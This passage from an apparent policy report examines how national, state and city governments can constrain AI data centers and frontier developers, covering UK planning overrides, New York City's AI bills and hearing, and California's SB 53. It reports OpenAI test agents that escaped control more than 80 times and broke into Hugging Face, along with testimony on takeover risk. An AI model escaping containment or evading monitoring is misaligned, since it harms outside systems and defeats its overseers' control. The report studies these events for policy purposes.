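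The federal government has other ways to help a data center. The President can exempt a plant from the Clean Air Act's hazardous-pollutant standards for up to two years if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. An exemption would cover only part of the NAACP's case, since its permit claims also concern smog-forming pollution. Congress could go further by passing a law that exempts data center power plants altogether.

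### How British ministers overrule councils

English councils decide most planning applications, but their powers come from Parliament, and ministers can overrule them. If a council refuses permission, the developer can appeal, and a minister can take over the appeal. This gives national politicians much more direct control over a private data center than any federal official has in the United States.

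Greystoke, a property developer, used this process for a data center on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London. The land is in the green belt, where planning rules strongly discourage building. Buckinghamshire Council refused Greystoke's first plan in September 2022, and a Conservative minister, Lee Rowley, dismissed the appeal in October 2023. The council refused a second, slightly larger design in June 2024. A new Labour government took over the second appeal and approved the data center on July 9, 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*.

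City AM's *Court ruling tests Britain’s £1bn data centre power plans* reports that the planning inspectors accepted the project would do great harm to the landscape, but thought the national demand for data centers outweighed it. The council understood the effects on Iver, but national officials gave more weight to benefits elsewhere. The data center's 90 megawatts would be a third of the power needed for GPT-6 Astra's training run, so its importance to frontier AI would be modest.

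The approval failed after two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged it in court. They argued that the government should have required an environmental impact assessment, a detailed study that developers must produce for projects likely to have significant effects. Officials had decided that Greystoke did not need one because it promised to limit its use of water and power, but the permission did not make all of those promises binding. On January 19, 2026, three days before the first hearing, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and agreed that the court should cancel the permission.

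After this concession, the government no longer defended the approval, but the planning dispute continued. Mondaq's *Government Concedes Buckinghamshire Data Centre Judicial Review* explained in March 2026 that the decision would return to the minister once the High Court had formally canceled the approval. It described a refusal as almost certain because the developer, Greystoke, had produced no environmental assessment, and predicted a delay of two years or more. That may be too confident, since Greystoke could still produce an assessment and ministers still want more data centers. Although the government conceded a mistake in how it used its power, it kept that power. Campaigners have since called for a review of two other data centers that ministers approved over councils' objections, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government datacentre planning decisions queried over environmental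 oversight admission*.

Ministers can now also take a project away from a council before the council refuses it. Under the Planning Act 2008, a minister can direct that a project of national significance go through a national process, in which the council can comment but a minister decides. The government issued such directions for a data center campus in Dartford in July 2026 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026)) and for another in Norfolk that December (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)).

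Britain's AI Growth Zones depend more on cooperation. The government announced them in January 2025 and chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. Councils and companies apply to host a zone, and the government offers help with grid connections and planning. A data center in a zone does not automatically get planning permission. The scheme could still weaken local resistance, because a council that refuses data centers may lose grid connections to a neighboring area.

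### When a town and national politicians both objected

A national government can also intervene in ways that help a town's residents stop a data center. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, voted 11 to 8 for a plan that would let Meta build the country's largest data center on farmland. Many residents objected to the loss of land and the amount of electricity the data center would use. In the local elections of March 2022, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that opposed the data center, won the most seats.

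National politicians were also turning against the project. In February, the Dutch government had announced a nine-month pause on most new data centers of this size. The Dutch state owned part of Meta's site, and the week after the local elections, the Senate urged ministers not to sell it. Meta suspended the project a few days later and abandoned it that summer.

It is hard to know which of these events mattered most. The new council would have inherited a plan its predecessor had adopted, and reversing it could have been slow and expensive. The national government could have kept its land. If ministers had been as eager for data centers as Britain's were in 2025, the residents' votes might have changed little. Meta had other sites in Europe and planned this one mainly for services such as Facebook, so the Zeewolde case is weak evidence about whether a town could delay a frontier model.

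### How China directs the location of computing power

China's national government plans the location of data centers more systematically. In 2022 it launched a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers within them. Four of the hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheaper than on the coast. These four suit AI training because it can run far from a company's engineers and customers. The government wanted the eight hubs to have at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

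Local officials in China could not easily hold a referendum against such a plan, and their careers depend on the Communist Party. But they also act on their own initiative, competing for data centers by offering cheap land, electricity and subsidies. Chinese media reported in 2025 that many of the resulting buildings stood nearly idle, so China seems to have had more trouble with local governments that build too much than with ones that refuse. The state controls where computing goes, but it does not own or run all of it, because companies such as Alibaba also own large data centers.

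### How much training capacity governments control

Governments own very little of the hardware used for frontier training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, up from 40 percent in 2019, though its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. Many of the clusters owned by governments or universities are scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, one of the U.S. Energy Department's most powerful, has about 44,000 AMD chips, fewer than half as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The department has planned a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which would be enough to train a frontier model. But no leading American laboratory is known to have trained its flagship model on a government machine.

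The federal government has more influence over frontier training than these figures suggest, because it controls chip exports and can override local rules. But so far it has left most decisions about sites to states and local governments.

Federal land could matter more in the 2030s. If developers finish all three campuses planned on it, in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina, they will have a combined 12.8 gigawatts. OpenAI alone expected to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, years before the campus in Paducah, Kentucky, is due to open.

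## Can a city regulate frontier models sold or used within it?

The New York City Council is considering a bill that would bar an AI model from the city unless an outside body had validated it and a human operator could shut it down. This is a market-access rule, which sets conditions on selling or using a product in a place, regardless of where the product was made. A developer could avoid the rule only by giving up customers in the city, not by moving its researchers or data centers. But New York is a small part of the market, the Constitution limits how much a city may burden interstate trade, and a company can do a great deal with a model it never sells.

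### The ten bills before the New York City Council

Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled the bills on September 25, 2026. She told Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that the city regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. She also compared the bills to a case study from a course she taught at Columbia University, on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act.

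Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, gives the bills' numbers in testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that objects to most of them. Shore News Network describes many of their terms. The main proposals are:

- Introduction 2602 would make it illegal to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city without third-party validation and a means of human shutdown. The penalty would be up to $25,000 per instance.
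- Introductions 2600 and 2605 would let people sue a company if foreseeable misuse of its AI harmed them and it had no reasonable safeguards. They would also give 25 percent of any money the city recovered to the person whose complaint led to it.
- Introductions 2601 and 504 deal with reports of AI safety incidents and with deceptive deepfakes.
- Introductions 2599 and 2603 deal with chatbots and disclosure.

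Other bills in the package would require emergency planning and protect employees who report dangers to public health or safety. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, writes that city contractors would have 24 hours to report an incident, while Shore News Network reports that the deadline would apply to city agencies. In either case, the city would mainly learn from the 24-hour rule about systems that it uses itself.

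The validation bill matters most to frontier developers. The validator would examine a model's performance, privacy, safety and disparate impact (whether it treats some groups of people worse than others). This test could be demanding, such as checking whether a model can break into computer networks, or easy, such as checking only whether it gives accurate answers. Tomkowitz objects, fairly, that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards the city has yet to write. Without those standards, it is hard to say how much the validation bill would improve safety.

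The Chamber also argues that the definition of an "AI model" could cover routine business software. A more narrowly targeted bill, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July, would have third parties verify whether AI developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. The verifier would therefore examine the company's conduct as well as its product.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as an instance. If each model is one instance, the maximum fine is $25,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each customer is one, a developer that sold an unvalidated model to 100,000 New Yorkers could owe $2.5 billion. The reward for complaints is equally uncertain because it is a quarter of the fine. At the maximum fine, one instance would bring a reward of $6,250, which would hardly persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career, but 10,000 instances would bring $62.5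 million.

A 2021 New York City law bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the employer has published a summary. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so some of those without reports may still have been complying. The city could monitor a handful of frontier developers much more easily than thousands of employers, but it would still need staff who could tell a serious validation from a superficial one.

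No vote on any of the ten AI bills is known as of early December 2026. CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026) reports that the council passed six bills on electric bicycles on December 3 and mentions no AI legislation.

### The hearing of October 5 and the subpoena to SpaceX

New York City's charter allows council committees to investigate the city's affairs, summon witnesses and question them under oath. If a witness ignores a subpoena, the council has to ask the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, to enforce it. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* reports that councils have seldom used this power, and that Menin issued no subpoenas in her first eight months as speaker. One reason for caution is that losing in court would make a council's later threats less convincing. Alex Camarda of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told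 the magazine that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one.

Menin invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but none came. After she threatened to use subpoenas, four of the companies confirmed that they would send someone, according to Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta*. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development. Google and Meta sent policy staff.

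All 51 council members took part in the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

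The company representatives answered under oath, as the privacy group EPIC noted. Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. None could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe, either. Dwyer said the exact chance did not matter, because 1, 10 and 20 percent were all unacceptable. According to KSAT, she added that developers should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Menin called her answer flippant, but it was a sworn statement about training that the council or a future plaintiff could compare with what OpenAI later does.

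In a letter responding to its subpoena, SpaceX said it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, CBS News reported. The council then gave the company formal notice that it would go to the state Supreme Court. Two days after the council announced the notice, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. The city seems to have taken no legal action beyond the notice.

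On October 16 Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's director of global government affairs, answered questions by video. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that Menin found her testimony neither credible nor acceptable. Devin Kim, an early employee of SpaceX's AI business, told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" permissible. Menin said she had seen Grok take only seconds to produce sexualized images with her face.

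The council therefore got all five companies to testify at very little cost, but it did not get the executives or the numbers it had asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI had been calling for regulation, which made it awkward for them to refuse. SpaceX is the better test of the council's power, and it agreed to testify once a court case looked likely.

### A ban on surveillance pricing

On November 12 the council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data and an algorithm to charge different customers different prices for the same thing. Common Dreams reports that one investigation found price differences of up to 23 percent on a large grocery delivery platform. Seattle had passed the first such city ban in September.

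Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the bill still lets a business offer loyalty programs, discounts for groups such as veterans, and discounts based only on a customer's purchases from that business. Customers may ask what data a business considered in setting their price, and city officials may demand the records. The city can fine a business up to $1,000 per violation, and each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that he would sign the bill, which takes effect a year later.

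A city can enforce this law much more easily than a rule on frontier models. Each violation is a sale to a particular customer, and an investigator can compare what two people paid. A delivery company can comply by turning off personalized prices in New York, without changing them in Chicago or altering how anyone builds pricing software. The law's critics mostly dispute its effects on local business. An Uber spokesman, for example, argued that small restaurants would find it harder to attract customers.

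One of the e-bike bills is closer to the AI proposal because it bans a product that companies make elsewhere. It forbids the sale and rental of bikes that can reach 25 miles an hour. A manufacturer can comply by limiting the speed of the bikes it ships to New York. An inspector can check that speed with a speedometer, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring the safety of a frontier model.

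Cities can also use existing consumer-protection laws. In March 2026 Baltimore sued X and xAI, alleging that Grok generated and distributed sexualized images of people without their consent, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026). If Baltimore won, xAI would have a strong reason to change the images Grok generates, but much less reason to change how capable its next model is.

### How a sales rule could affect a model made elsewhere

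A developer in San Francisco could respond to New York's validation bill by meeting the requirements with the model it sells everywhere, making a separate version for New York, or no longer selling there. Only the first would extend the bill's effect to the development of models sold elsewhere.

*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the law professor Anu Bradford, explains why companies often follow European Union rules worldwide. The market must be too valuable to leave, and making one product must be cheaper than making two. New York City has 8.5 million residents, about 2.5 percent of the country's population, and perhaps 4.5 percent of its economic output. If a developer had $30 billion of sales a year, half of them in the United States, its sales in the city might be between $375 million and $675 million. Most companies would pay for an audit to keep that much revenue, but few would redesign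 their main product for it if they had another choice.

Suppose that validation took a month and that a new model would raise the developer's sales by 10 percent. Holding the model back everywhere would cost about $250 million in sales, compared with $3 million to $6 million for holding it back only in New York and selling the old model there in the meantime. The developer would almost certainly release the model elsewhere first. New Yorkers would get it a month late, and its training would not have changed.

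A required feature works differently because a developer can build it once and use it everywhere. A chatbot that warned users about privacy in New York could easily do so in Ohio. A company that runs a model in its own data centers can already turn off its servers, so the shutdown requirement is easy to meet but might add little safety. Menin seemed unsure of its value. Before the hearing, she told CBS News that she wanted to ask the companies how such a switch would work and whether it would be effective.

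To sell a separate version in New York, a developer would use billing and IP addresses to identify users in the city. This would work fairly well for business accounts but badly for everyone else, because commuters from New Jersey use the same phones in both places and anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network. The developer would also have to keep an older model running, or maintain different settings, for a small group of users.

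A developer that withdrew from New York would lose more than its local sales. A bank headquartered in Manhattan probably wants one AI system for all its staff, so the developer could lose the bank's business in every other city too. Menin said in CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* that the companies she invited together employ tens of thousands of New Yorkers. Withdrawing could put a company in the absurd position of being unable to let its own Manhattan staff use its product.

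Developers have left markets larger than a city, at least for a while. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, which has about 59 million people. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Italy obtained a small change in development, but it was relying on EU privacy law. In 2024 Meta withheld a new set of models from the whole EU because it considered the rules there too unpredictable.

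If other cities copied New York's bill, together they would have more influence, but only to a limited extent, because the ten largest American cities have about 26 million residents, less than 8 percent of the national population. The cities would also need the same standards, because a developer facing ten different validation procedures might find it easier to leave several of them.

### The constitutional limit on burdening interstate commerce

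The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states and cities may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is the dormant Commerce Clause. (State law might also override the New York bills, which is a separate question.)

Local laws most clearly break the rule when they favor local businesses. In *Dean Milk Co. v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that banned the sale of pasteurized milk in Madison, Wisconsin, unless it was processed at a plant within five miles of the city center. The city said it was protecting public health, but it could have inspected distant plants or relied on other inspectors. A New York City law that accepted only validators based in the city could be struck down for the same reason.

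A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which a judge decides whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is now the leading case. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians ate about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it came from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers who could not vote in California.

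The producers lost 5 to 4. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes what people do elsewhere. They disagreed about the balancing test:

- Four justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Farmers could change all their operations, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there.
- Three justices, two of whom had also joined the first group, thought that judges have no way to weigh economic costs against the moral benefit of treating pigs better.
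- Four dissenters would have let the case continue. They thought the producers had plausibly alleged a heavy burden, including a 9.2 percent increase in production costs.

Perault and Ramaswamy say a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden could well be substantial, but voted for California because she did not think a court could weigh it against the law's benefits. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test in some form. *Ross* therefore helps a city that wants to regulate products from elsewhere, but less than the result suggests.

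### Would the validation bill survive?

The industry starts from the claim that a frontier model is a single national product. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that users can evade a local block so easily that a developer would struggle to keep its model out of one state, and keeping it out of one city would be harder still. If so, the developer would have to follow the strictest local rule everywhere, and a council representing 2.5 percent of Americans would set policy for the rest. They add that start-ups would suffer most, since they have few lawyers and cannot easily pass on the cost. Tomkowitz also warns of conflicting obligations for businesses that operate in several jurisdictions.

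The pork producers made a similar complaint, and the city could reply much as California did. The bill would apply equally to developers from Brooklyn and San Francisco. It would regulate only sales and use within the city, and a company that disliked it could stay out of that market. An AI developer can also trace its customers more easily than a farmer can. A farmer sells a pig to a packer and may never learn which state the pork ends up in, whereas OpenAI has an account for each paying customer. Requiring only reasonable efforts to identify New Yorkers would solve most of the problem of users disguising their locations.

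Open-weight models are harder for the city to regulate. A developer in Paris that publishes its weights has no user accounts and cannot tell who runs the model in Brooklyn. If the bill made that developer liable, the developer would have to get validation before publishing anywhere, or stop publishing. New York could avoid this by placing the duty on the business that deploys the model in the city.

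The city may have more trouble with the benefit side of the test than with the burden side. Validation for privacy or discrimination would help New Yorkers even if no other city required it. With catastrophic risk, though, a criminal could use an unvalidated model in Newark to attack a hospital in Manhattan, and the bill would protect New Yorkers from such an attack only if it led developers to make their models safer everywhere. To show a large local benefit, the city might therefore have to claim the nationwide effect that its opponents complain about.

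A court would probably uphold a validation rule with clear standards, modest costs and a focus on harms to users in the city. The reported bill is vaguer, so its prospects are uncertain. Some courts are still willing to strike down laws that control transactions elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision against a Minnesota drug-pricing law that applied to sales outside the state between manufacturers and wholesalers if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan. New York should therefore avoid setting terms for a contract between a developer in California and a cloud company in Texas.

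The council might back down before any judge ruled. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, a 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on interstate-commerce grounds. Gioino reports that the task force's first target, Colorado, greatly weakened its law five weeks after the department sued. A city with a budget deficit could easily do the same.

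### Models that a company never sells

A developer can train a model, test it and use it for research for months before selling it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to find out about it. Validation before sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The gap grows as developers rely more on their own models. Coxon testified that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He also said that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves by doing the research that people do now. A company could then gain a lot from a model without selling it. It might even keep its best model private to avoid validation, in which case its most dangerous system would get less outside scrutiny than the models it sells.

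The word "deploy" in the bill might narrow this gap. If it covers use by a company's own employees, Anthropic would need validation before its Manhattan staff could use an unreleased model. But Anthropic could avoid this by restricting the model to its San Francisco office. The rule would still not cover training unless a court read "deploy" very broadly.

The council's other proposals would affect a company's internal work slightly more. An employee in New York who reported a dangerous internal project might be protected from retaliation. But the reward for complaints would probably not apply, because it requires a violation of city rules, and no city rule would forbid the project. The right to sue concerns people who misuse a company's AI, so it would not cover the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test, since nobody had misused them.

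The council could subpoena a developer's records even without a sale. OpenAI wrote to the council before the hearing that strengthening its safeguards can mean pausing training. The council could ask for records of any such pauses and what went wrong, as long as it could connect the request to the city's affairs. OpenAI might well fight the demand to protect its trade secrets. Even if the council won, it would learn about a dangerous training run but gain no power to stop it.

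## What do state laws such as California's leave for cities to decide?

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, applies to a developer from the start of a training run, so it covers models that a city rule on sales would miss. It also stops California's cities from writing similar rules. San Francisco keeps its general powers over land, taxes and purchasing, and its city attorney can sue companies under state law. New York City may have more room to regulate, depending on how courts read New York State's new law on frontier models. Congress could narrow the powers of both states and cities, but had not done so by early December 2026.

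### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These definitions do not depend on where the company or its computers are, so a laboratory that moved its training to Texas would still meet them. To enforce the law against it, however, California would need some connection with the company, such as staff or customers in the state.

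Large frontier developers have the most duties:

- They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they use, how they protect model weights and how they use outside evaluators. They must also follow it.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
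- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
- They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Smaller frontier developers have only the last two duties and a shorter version of the second.

The summaries on internal use cover even models that a company never sells. But these summaries are confidential, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services stop a training run or order a developer to change it.

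The law does not set a safety standard either. Each company writes its own framework and risks a penalty for breaking it, which gives the company a reason to promise little. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

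SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A start-up with less revenue would have to report incidents but would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it failed to.

Under SB 813, a California law of 2026, the state approves private organizations to assess AI systems. Under AB 1405, another law of that year, AI auditors would register with the state and follow rules on their independence. These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but they do not seem to restore the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53, since a register of auditors does not oblige a laboratory to hire one. California has been more willing to require audits for harm to children. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports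 that another 2026 law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

### What the clause on local rules forbids

SB 53 overrides any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city, county or local agency adopts on or after January 1, 2025, if the measure is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns how they manage catastrophic risk.

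SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

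San Francisco could therefore still adopt many rules that affect AI laboratories:

| Possible San Francisco measure | Would the clause override it? |
|---|---|
| A permit for frontier training, with city inspectors who check for catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A ban on training frontier models because they might escape control | Almost certainly |
| Limits on the size, noise or power use of any large data center | No |
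| Fire, building and workplace safety rules for all businesses | No |
| A higher tax rate for AI companies | Probably not, unless the rate depends on their safety measures |
| Outside safety tests for AI products that the city buys | Probably not, though a refusal to buy anything from developers with weak safety policies would be riskier |
| Rules on biased hiring tools or deepfakes | No, though other state laws might |
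| A hearing at which laboratories testify about their training | No, because a hearing is not a rule |

Some measures would be hard to classify. Suppose San Francisco required laboratories to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks that cost local businesses $10 million. Such attacks fall far below SB 53's threshold, so the city could argue that its rule did not address catastrophic risk. A laboratory would reply that the same safeguards prevent both small and large attacks, so the city was in effect regulating catastrophic risk.

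Even if the city won that argument, California courts can strike down a local law that enters a field the state has fully occupied, even if no statute expressly overrides it. SB 53's narrow wording helps the city here, since the legislature could have reserved all regulation of AI safety for the state but did not.

The city's purpose could matter too. A limit on electricity use would probably survive if officials adopted it to protect the grid. If they announced that it was meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, a laboratory would have good evidence that the clause covered it. Either way, the limit would have little effect on the laboratories, because they train their largest models elsewhere.

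San Francisco might also claim that AI safety is one of the municipal affairs its charter protects, but judges would very probably agree with the state that a disaster with more than 50 victims is a statewide concern. The legislature often declares a statewide concern when it overrides charter cities. SB 53's findings contain no such declaration, but judges decide the question for themselves. Residents could not avoid the clause with a ballot measure either, because an ordinance that voters adopt is still city law.

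San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot require a Cambridge-style permit for AI research unless the legislature changes the law. Cambridge could make federal safety guidelines binding and add stricter rules. California, by contrast, decided not to require independent safety audits of frontier developers and then barred its cities from requiring them.

### California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing

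No penalty under SB 53 is known as of early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. Such disputes are likely because SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has instead used older laws to challenge how a laboratory develops its models. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

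California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during testing and, for weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

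The complaint's title page names two California laws. The unfair-competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

SB 53 might have been a poor basis for the case, because the Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident. An incident qualifies if it leads to catastrophic harm, or if someone dies or is hurt because a developer lost control of a model or its weights. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but Bonta would have had to prove each part of that definition. He might have found it easier to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework, since he alleges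 that it ignored its internal policies.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for penalties, whereas under the older laws Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. With two OpenAI entities named, 80 violations would cost $400,000. If the judge found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion.

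A court order could affect development far more than either sum. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing its most capable models until it could contain them, California would be controlling development directly. OpenAI could not end the case by leaving the state, since the case concerns what the company has already done.

OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. It could also argue that he is stretching the definition of a public nuisance, which traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and foul smells. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar use of public nuisance law to hold Johnson & Johnson responsible for the opioid crisis. California courts have been more receptive to such claims, but none has ruled on the OpenAI case.

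The lawsuit is stronger evidence that a state is willing to confront an AI lab than that it can control one. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Peterson's theory, a government with so much to lose should be very cautious, yet California sued.

### What city attorneys can do with state law

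Some local government lawyers can sue under the same laws as Attorney General Rob Bonta. California's unfair-competition law lets district attorneys sue in the name of the people of the state, as can the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 residents, which include Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose. Mountain View and Menlo Park, where Google and Meta are based, are too small to qualify, but their counties' district attorneys could sue the companies.

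A city attorney could probably seek penalties for violations throughout California, not just in the city. The California Supreme Court let Orange County's district attorney do so in 2020. A single local lawyer might therefore pursue an AI lab over statements it made to all Californians.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has used the unfair-competition law against AI services. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of people into pornography without their consent. NBC Bay Area's *City attorney takes on companies that produce nonconsensual AI-generated pornography* reports that some were in Britain or Estonia. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22 such services, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

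Chiu's cases concern the harm a product does. Winning them could take a website offline without affecting how OpenAI trains its next model. Baltimore has sued a frontier developer over Grok's sexualized images, but that suit also concerns the product. No California city attorney is known to have sued a frontier developer over how it builds or tests models.

Chiu could probably bring a case much like Bonta's. California law also lets a city attorney sue to end a public nuisance in the city. Santa Clara County brought a public nuisance suit against lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and San Francisco and other local governments joined it. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million. That is encouraging for a city that wants compensation, but a case that takes nineteen years can't stop a dangerous training run unless a judge grants an early temporary order.

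SB 53's clause on local rules should not block such a suit, because the city attorney would be applying state law, not a city ordinance. It is less clear whether the city attorney could base the suit on a breach of SB 53 itself. The unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can often use it against a company that has broken another law. OpenAI would object that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. But that restriction applies to "a civil penalty described in this section", and another provision preserves remedies under existing law, so the wording slightly favors the city.

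Getting evidence would be harder. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state with a large legal staff cannot get the records it wants before suing, a city would struggle too. The legislature could also revoke a city's right to sue at any time.

### What New York's RAISE Act could mean for New York City

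New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to make it more like SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and its thresholds for computation and revenue are similar. It is stricter in a few ways, since developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

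The act's effect on New York City's ten AI bills depends on its provisions about local law. A clause worded like California's would override the parts of the validation bill that concern catastrophic risk, but not the parts on privacy and discrimination. Without an express clause, a court would have to decide whether the legislature had implicitly barred local regulation.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered implied preemption in *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025). A 2019 city law limited greenhouse gas emissions from most buildings larger than 25,000 square feet. Apartment owners in Queens and Manhattan argued that a state climate law passed the same year left no room for local rules on the subject. The court disagreed. The state law set ambitious statewide targets but preserved the duty to comply with local laws, and the judges found no sign that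 the legislature had meant to stop the city from doing more.

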